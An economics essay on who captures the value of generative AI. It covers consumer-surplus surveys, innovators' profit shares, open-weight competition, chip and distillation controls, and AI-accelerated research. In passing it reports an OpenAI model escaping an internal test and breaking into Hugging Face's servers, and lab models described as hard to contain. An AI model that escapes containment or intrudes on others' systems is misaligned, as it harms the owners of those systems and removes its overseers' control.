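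It isn't clear which survey the $98 came from. Slides by Collis describe 2,000 users surveyed at the end of 2024. But *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports surveying only 502 people in December 2024, and it gives the same $98 average for a larger survey in July 2025.

That paper updates the estimate with a March 2026 survey of 2,000 American users on Prolific, an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, for giving up all AI tools for a month. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of users who refused each amount. The area under the curve up to $500 gives the average value, and the median is the amount that half of users would refuse.

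| Survey | Average value per month | Median value per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $98 | $0.52 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly lower | Not known | More | $183 billion |

The July 2026 figure comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the surveys. The average value had slipped since March, so all of the growth came from new users.

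### What the surveys miss

Nobody in these surveys had to give up AI, and people often answer differently when no real money is involved. They also tend to demand more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that their question is the right one for tools people already use, and that any bias probably affects every survey alike, which would make the estimated growth in value more reliable than the estimated level.

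The level depends heavily on the $500 cap. The published average and median imply that the share of users refusing an offer of p dollars is about

1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ 11.48)^0.41)

A cap of $200 instead of $500 would lower the average from $124.50 to about $64, and the yearly total from $172 billion to about $90 billion. A cap of $1,000 would raise the total to about $280 billion, and with no cap the average would be infinite because the curve flattens so slowly. The researchers call their $500 cap conservative because 12% of respondents refused even that amount. But half of users would give up AI for less than $12 a month, so most of the $172 billion comes from a minority who say they value it very highly.

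The estimate could be too low or too high for other reasons. People can put off some tasks for a month, so they might value a year of access at more than twelve times as much. Respondents may also forget the AI built into search engines and customer service. But people who join online panels may be keener on AI than other users, and the total doesn't subtract harms such as compulsive use or lost skills.

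The comparison with revenue is even shakier. The researchers use a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for that year. This figure excludes sales to businesses, but almost half of the respondents used AI at work, and some had employer-paid subscriptions. The comparison therefore includes some of the value of business use but not what businesses paid.

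No lab could charge $124.50 a month either, because the question was about losing every AI tool at once, and the average respondent used 2.6 of them. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini. The researchers found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and they think the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. If so, competition would pass most of the value to users even if the surveys measured it perfectly.

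### Nordhaus's 2.2%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think their result fits a well-known finding by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In 2004 Nordhaus estimated how much of the gain from new technology American companies had kept since the Second World War. He looked at profits from innovation beyond the normal return on investment and risk, which he called Schumpeterian profits after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

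Nordhaus used prices to infer who gains from innovation. If innovators keep most of the gain when production becomes more efficient, profits rise and prices fall only a little. If competitors copy them quickly, prices fall and customers get the gain. For American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators kept 7% of the gain in the first year and that this profit then shrank by 20% a year, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

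Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year for good. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, and about $35 in total, while the savings go on. To compare the two streams, economists discount future money, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. The innovator's share is then

first-year share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + erosion rate)

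A discount rate of about 9% gives 7% × 9 ÷ 29, or 2.2%, which is Nordhaus's estimate.

The finding suggests that investors can be right about a technology and wrong about its profits. Shares in computer, software and telecoms companies gained about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus calculated that this gain would make sense if innovators in those industries kept 90% of the benefits. At the share innovators had historically kept, the gain should have been about $400 billion. In a follow-up paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), he blamed the bubble on the "alchemist fallacy".

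Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over very different industries. Weather forecasters can't keep their knowledge to themselves, so almost all of its value goes to the public. Drug companies have strong patents on well-defined products and may keep a large share. Nordhaus thought innovators' share might be lower than average in computing and software, where imitators arrive quickly and information is cheap to copy.

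Language models are also cheap to copy. If the profit from an advance halves every four months, the formula gives the innovator about 0.3% of the value instead of 2.2%. To keep 2.2%, a lab would have to start with about half of the value instead of 7%. But a lab that keeps releasing better models earns something on each, and scarce chips or a small number of sellers could raise the first-year share well above 7%. We can't tell from the historical average whether these gains would outweigh the losses from copying.

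Nordhaus's 2.2% also measures profit, whereas Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate that 7% of the value went to the labs in 2024 uses revenue. OpenAI lost money in 2025, so its share by Nordhaus's measure was negative.

### When every firm has the same tool

Businesses that use AI may not keep the gain either. Suppose a contract review takes $100 of a lawyer's time and law firms charge clients $120 for it. The first firm to use the $10 contract checker can go on charging $120 and earn $110 per review instead of $20. A rival with the same checker can charge $100, and another $80. Once every firm has the checker, the price settles near $30, so each firm earns $20 again and clients get the $90 saving.

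The firms still need the checker, because a firm without it would spend $100 on a review that sells for $30. If the seller raised its price to every firm at once, the firms could pass most of the increase on to clients. The next-best checker limits the seller's price, so an application builder or a lab can earn good profits from customers whose own profits haven't risen.

Freelancers may already be losing some of the gains from generative AI to their clients. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Most of them used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Their accounts suggest that clients who use the same tools set prices based on the faster working time. The interviews illustrate how this can happen but don't establish how common it is.

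Gains can also disappear without a fall in price. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that books containing substantial AI text were entering the market faster than revenue was growing, which reduced what each book earned. If readers spend $1 million in total and the number of books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, average revenue per book falls from $1,000 to $500. A writer who works twice as fast then earns no more than before. Readers have more choice, but whether they are better off depends on the quality of the books.

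The broadest evidence on prices comes from *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. They compared the quarter of industries that used AI most with all the others. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly, and labour's share of costs also fell. This is what you would expect if competition were passing savings on to customers, but Highfill and Samuels make no causal claim. Language models may not explain the difference, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, inflation in those years hit some industries much harder than others, and the result was similar for industries that were already using AI in 2018. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) reports the same pattern for technology in general,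 with prices rising more slowly in industries that had unusually strong productivity growth.

### Where prices went up

Some sellers have raised prices while adding AI. Adobe raised the price of a photography package by 50%, and Intuit raised the price of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45% in August 2025, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026). Official statistics count these increases entirely as inflation, with no adjustment for any improvement from the AI features. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also suggests AI features may explain part of the rise in software prices. Customers who can't easily switch accounting software can't easily force its maker to share any savings.

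Cheaper expertise can even raise prices at the top of a market, as law firms show. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that revenue at the largest American firms grew 13% in 2025 while their billable hours barely changed. Demand grew faster at cheaper firms, and firms with less revenue per lawyer reported using AI more thoroughly.

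For example, suppose a leading firm has costs of $300 an hour and charges everyone the same rate. One group of clients has 60 hours of work and will pay up to $600 an hour, and another has 40 hours and will pay up to $1,000. At $600 the firm sells 100 hours and makes a profit of $30,000. At $1,000 it sells 40 hours and makes $28,000, so it charges $600. Now a cheaper firm uses AI to win 20 of the first group's hours. The leading firm would make only $24,000 at $600 but still $28,000 at $1,000, so it raises its rate to $1,000. Its remaining clients pay more because of AI, although the firm makes less than before.

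The leading firms in the data were earning more, so something else must also have been helping them. Zhang and colleagues note that much of the movement of work between firms began before generative AI. They work for micro1, which produces some of the legal AI tests they cite, but their revenue findings don't depend on those tests.

Their study has a clearer example of value reaching users. For nearly two decades, at least one party had no lawyer in 9.5% to 12.1% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners. That share rose to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Relative to prisoners' cases in the same districts, the increase was 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend.

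Suppose someone has a $5,000 claim. A lawyer would charge $3,500 and win 60% of the time, for an expected loss of $500. Without a lawyer, the person would win 30% of the time but have to do $2,000 worth of drafting, which also gives an expected loss of $500, so they drop the claim. If AI cuts the drafting to $500, pursuing the claim without a lawyer has an expected gain of $1,000, and the person may pay no more than the price of a chatbot subscription. The data don't show how many of these people won, and the people they sued may be worse off.

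### Adopters' profits

Company accounts show little gain so far outside the technology industry. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, found that profit margins and revenue per employee had risen at seven technology giants but stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, according to EconoTimes' *Slok Says AI Token Costs Are Pressuring Margins at Some U.S. Companies* (2026).

Flat margins could mean that AI saved companies nothing, or that it saved them a lot and competition forced them to pass the savings on to customers. Surveys suggest that most firms have had little saving to pass on. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Carollo and colleagues also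 judge that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity so far.

Other studies are more positive. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), American executives thought AI had made their firms more productive, although the measured gains were smaller than they thought. They said the gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, not from cutting costs. A firm is more likely to keep these gains, at least until its rivals copy the product. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms that used AI more widely also performed better. But *Firm Data on AI* found that firms that were already more productive were more likely to use AI, so AI may not be the cause of the better performance.

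None of these studies tracks savings, prices and profits for the same firms, so none can measure how much of their savings firms pass on.

### A small share of a very large total

Even if users receive nearly all the value, a few labs could become very profitable. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the new value to go to users but say the labs could still make money. Suppose three labs equally split the share of AI's value that model makers keep.

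| AI's value per year | Profit of each lab if the three keep 2.2% | Profit of each lab if the three keep 7% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $7 billion | $23 billion |
| $5 trillion | $37 billion | $117 billion |
| $10 trillion | $73 billion | $233 billion |

At the earlier multiple of 25, Anthropic needs about $70 billion of profit a year to justify its November valuation. It could earn that if AI were worth $10 trillion a year, about 9% of the world's current output, and the three labs together kept 2.2% of the value, leaving 97.8% for users, suppliers and everyone else. If the labs kept 7%, AI would need to be worth $3 trillion a year.

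The labs also have to share the innovators' portion with their suppliers. Nvidia's operating profit is running at about $310 billion a year. If that were 7% of AI's value, that value would be about $4.4 trillion a year, before counting any profit for TSMC, the cloud companies or the labs. The American household surplus of $183 billion is about 4% of that, and the surveys of executives don't suggest that business use makes up the difference. Much of Nvidia's profit therefore depends on value that investors expect AI to create later.

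## What could stop the copying

Users get most of the value of language models partly because rivals catch up with each new model within months. If they couldn't do so as easily, the leading labs would keep more of the profit. Catching up might become harder if companies stopped publishing their models' weights, governments restricted copying, labs stopped selling their best models, or one lab's AI began to improve itself too quickly for others to keep up.

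### Why companies give models away

A company that sells computing can profit by giving a model away. Suppose contract reviews cost $6 each, customers buy a billion a year, and whoever hosts the model earns $1 on each. A cloud company spends $500 million to train an equally good model and gives it away. The price falls towards $3, and customers buy three billion reviews a year. The extra two billion earn hosts $2 billion a year, so the cloud company recovers its training cost in a year if it hosts a quarter of them.

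Alibaba has a cloud business of this kind. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes a price war that began in China in May 2024, when Alibaba cut a model's price by 97% and Baidu made its main models free. Large companies could afford this because cheap models brought customers to their clouds. Start-ups couldn't, because running a model cost them more than the large companies charged for one. Nvidia can benefit from free models without a cloud business because it sells chips to the companies that host them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that free AI is good for chips and data centres.

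DeepSeek has less to sell alongside its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described open source as more cultural than commercial, and thinks closed models give only a short-lived advantage when technology is changing fast. Publishing a strong model also makes a lab famous, which helps it hire.

Executives' statements are weak evidence of motives, so *Competing for the Future of AI*, by the economists Jamison and Yu (2026), tries to infer motives from what companies do. They used Hugging Face data on how open each model was and how widely developers adopted it. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They think the rest of the benefit comes later, as developers adapt the model, its owner learns from their work, and the next model is better and attracts more developers.

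Jamison and Yu inferred those later gains rather than observing them. They assumed that each owner picks the most profitable degree of openness, then calculated how large the gains must be to justify that choice. In their results, a company that published for prestige or by mistake would look like one that expected large profits. They also had only a short history to work with.

If publishing a model pays off partly through the next one, open release depends on companies expecting to keep developing models. Suppose publishing a model costs its owner $100 million, brings in $40 million immediately, and would bring in another $100 million through the next model. The owner needs at least a 60% chance of reaching the next model to expect to break even. A lab that is running out of money therefore has less reason to publish.

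### If the publishers stop

In 2024 Azoulay and colleagues expected a few incumbents to control the market. They thought the best hope for open models might be a single "rogue" technology giant that published its models out of self-interest, perhaps to strengthen its products in neighbouring markets, recruit scarce researchers, or gain influence over technical standards. They had Meta in mind, but doubted that it would keep publishing under competitive pressure.

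Meta now publishes the weights of some models and keeps others private. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, without publishing its weights. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far.

This fits Habibi's (2025) finding, which Jamison and Yu cite, that the incentive to publish a model may weaken as it approaches the frontier. A company well behind the frontier gives up little by publishing, because few people would have paid for its model anyway. Yet Meta may not earn much from Wonder. As Patience points out, Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell the model through, and Spark Open will be good enough for many of the buyers Wonder needs. If Meta decides it wants those buyers, it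 has a reason to make its next open release weaker or later.

Chinese companies now do most of what Azoulay and colleagues hoped a rogue giant would do. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Some of these companies are under financial pressure. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training very large models in January 2025, and its team joined Alibaba's cloud division. Zhipu raised its API prices by 67–100% when it released GLM-5 in February 2026, and DeepSeek multiplied its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August.

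A company that publishes its model's weights can't raise prices much, because other companies can host the same weights and charge less. If it wants to charge as much as a closed lab, it must eventually stop publishing its best models. That is probably a bigger threat to open weights than a sudden loss of interest.

Even if every publisher stopped releasing weights, the effect would be gradual, because people would keep the weights they had already downloaded. The best open models are now about four to eight months behind the frontier. After a year without new releases they would be 16 to 20 months behind, but they would still limit the price of every task they could do. One publisher near the frontier would also be enough to restore the pressure on prices, and that publisher might be a government. Mozilla notes that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers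 and released the weights, data and training code. But a public model would hold down prices for difficult work only if it stayed close to the frontier, which would mean paying for a new model every few months.

### Restricting distillation and chips

The Next Web (2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale. The agencies' advisory didn't forbid anything. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

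People disagree about how much a crackdown would achieve. An American official told Reuters (2026) that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The advisory would mainly benefit the labs with the strongest closed models. Raising prices wouldn't stop copiers, since the tokens they need cost little. The labs would have to verify who their customers are, so honest customers would face more checks. A crackdown aimed only at Chinese companies would also help American followers, who could keep learning from the leaders' answers while Moonshot couldn't.

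The government has gone further on chips. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese customers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

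To estimate what that would be worth to a leading lab, suppose Moonshot were the only publisher of strong open models, and each release matched the best closed model of four months earlier. If it released a model every six months, the best open model would be four months behind on release day and ten months behind just before the next release, for an average of seven months. If it released one a year, the average would be ten. In the earlier example of a model that earned $1 billion a month while it led, those three extra months would bring in $3 billion. The real gain would be smaller, because other publishers would fill some of the gaps and another leading lab might catch up first.

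The chip rule would help the American labs and American publishers of open models, such as Meta. Nvidia and the owners of the foreign data centres would lose sales. The rule might also help Huawei, which makes China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But running a finished model doesn't show that Huawei can supply enough chips to develop the next one. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

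The limits on chips would probably slow Chinese labs' research, which involves trying many ideas, more than any single training run.

### The argument over banning Chinese models

In July 2026, American policymakers debated whether to block Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to warn of the models' risks, according to an Axios report cited by ifeng. On the same day, nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to block them.

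On 24 July, Huang used his first post on X to publish an open letter defending open weights. Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI signed within a day, Google signed the day after, and within three days the letter had 77 signatories. It also defended distillation as a legitimate technique that companies throughout the industry use. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had considered a ban and decided against it.

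ifeng reads the dispute as a straightforward conflict between companies that sell models and companies that gain when models are cheap. This explains the sides well, apart from OpenAI, which joined both. A company can consistently support American open models and fear Chinese ones, however, and a commercial motive doesn't make a security warning false.

The defenders had a security argument of their own. According to ifeng, an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test that month, while its safeguards were off, and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Safety restrictions stopped American commercial models from helping to analyse the attack, so the people investigating it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on local machines.

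A ban might have raised the labs' prices less than either side assumed. Suppose a task is worth $100 and the leading model succeeds 90% of the time, a Chinese open model 80% and an American open model 70%. Both open models cost $1. By the earlier formula, the leader can charge up to $11, and a ban on the Chinese model would raise this limit to $21. But if another American lab sells a model as good as the leader's for $8, the leader can't charge more than $8 with or without the ban.

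For the hardest tasks, competition among the labs already keeps prices down. A ban on the Chinese models would matter more for easy tasks, where OpenAI had just cut Luna's price to compete with cheap open models. Under a ban, American open models would be the cheapest alternative, so Meta might gain at least as much as OpenAI. Customers in other countries could still use the Chinese models.

### Government access before release

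The US government has also begun to examine the labs' own models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but said it did not require licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

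A lab earning $1 billion a month would lose about $0.6 billion if it withdrew its model for 19 days and its customers went elsewhere. Delaying a release shortens the lab's lead only over rivals that make the same discoveries independently. They keep working in the meantime, so a 30-day delay would cut a four-month lead over them to three months. Companies that learn by distillation can't start until the model is on sale, so the delay holds them up too.

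The rule therefore helps foreign labs, which don't have to wait. It could also protect the largest American labs from newcomers, if newcomers find it harder to satisfy officials. The government could order Anthropic to switch off a model because Anthropic runs it, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model once it has been copied to thousands of computers. Officials who worry about an open-weight model would have to stop its publication, which might make them stricter with American open-weight releases than with closed ones.

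### Keeping the best models private

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were debating whether future frontier models should be kept internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

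If a lab doesn't release a model, copiers can't distil it and may not even learn that it exists. But if only one lab withheld its best model, it would lose customers to the other leading labs. Suppose two labs each sell a model that succeeds 90% of the time on a task worth $100. They charge $10 per task, and each answer costs them $3. Both then develop a model that succeeds 95% of the time, but only one releases it, at the same $10. To keep its customers, the other must cut its price to $5, which reduces its margin per task from $7 to $2.

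If both labs hold back their newest models, they avoid that loss for a while. Copiers then have four to eight months to match the models still on sale, after which they can offer 90% success for little more than the cost of running the model. The labs would protect their newest work, but the rest of their business would become a commodity. Anthropic's revenue would suffer quickly, because most of it comes from its newest models.

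So a lab has a strong financial reason not to act alone. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. The law wouldn't force it to release a profitable model. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, though according to Mowshowitz the founders and employees together can overrule it.

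A lab could also earn money from a private model by selling only finished work. For example, a customer could send in a contract and get back a review, without API access to the model. A copier would learn less from this, since it couldn't give the model thousands of chosen problems and might see only the final result. But some products still reveal more than the result, since anyone with a subscription to a coding agent can watch it work.

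Closing the API could cost a lab a lot of revenue. According to Patience, the Wall Street Journal reported that two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If those customers build their own products on Claude, closing the API would put that revenue at risk. The lab's models would also disappear from other companies' products. Google's new Gemini agent, for example, chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job based on quality and cost. Application builders would move to open models or to labs that still sold tokens, and their spending would help fund those rivals' next models.

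Withholding a model makes more commercial sense if the lab can use it for something more valuable than selling tokens. Anthropic thinks its own research is such a use.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which agents can build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves future versions of Claude. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and says that it hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's business depends on this plan.

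If Anthropic's AI produced improvements faster than others could learn about them, each copy would be further out of date by the time it appeared.

By May 2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and the average engineer now ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. But more code doesn't mean equally faster progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a report on the effect that Anthropic commissioned from the research organisation METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

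Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio's sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report came out shortly before Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a finding of rapid progress.

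The redactions suggest that Anthropic's advantage depends partly on keeping its research methods secret. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes that rivals could use those methods if they knew them.

Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own AI development. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to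 The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The conflict may be partly about wording. Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps build its successors, while Anthropic uses the same phrase for AI that does so with no human help. The situation may also have changed in six weeks, or Google may have judged its progress differently for different audiences. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, found that coding agents were speeding up the company's research but still performed unevenly.

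Even a large speed-up at one lab may not widen its lead, because followers may speed up as well. Suppose a leader and a follower have been progressing at the same pace, with the leader four months ahead, and the leader then doubles its speed. The table shows their positions a year later, with ability measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Follower's speed | Gap in ability | Time the leader needs to cover that gap |
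|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 months of old progress | 8 months |
| 1.6 times the old speed | 8.8 | 4.4 months |
| Doubled | 4 | 2 months |

If the follower gains nothing from AI, its lag doubles and the gap in ability becomes four times as large. If it gains as much as the leader, the gap in ability stays the same, but the leader now covers it in two months, so its lead in time halves.

Followers' research will probably speed up too, because the leaders sell the tools. Despite the leaders' restrictions on building competitors, a lab in Beijing or Paris can run experiments with a public coding agent or an open-weight model that is a few months behind. The leader's advantage is the difference between its private tools and the best ones available to everybody. If its private model doubles the speed of research and a public one raises it by 60%, the leader moves only 25% faster than its follower.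 Each model a leader releases reduces this advantage, which gives it another reason to keep its best models private.

Research agents may also make it easier for followers to rediscover a hidden method. They let a small lab try many more ideas than it could when it depended on scarce human researchers, and once a rival's product has shown what is possible, the lab knows roughly where to look. Amodei has accepted that AI of this kind might let anyone build a good model, which supports Narayanan and Kapur's doubt that it will give one lab a runaway lead.

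Their scepticism is easiest to accept while people still direct most of the work and the leading labs stay close together. It would be less convincing if the doubling METR reported continued at Anthropic and no other lab matched it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index in November, so no such gap had appeared between public models. The labs' private models may differ more.

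Chips could still give the largest labs an advantage. Agents can easily propose ideas, but a lab needs chips to test them, and a follower can't copy chips. If AI makes researchers plentiful, computing power becomes the main limit on progress, and the labs with the most chips gain the most. The companies that sell and rent out chips could then ask for a larger share of the lead's value.
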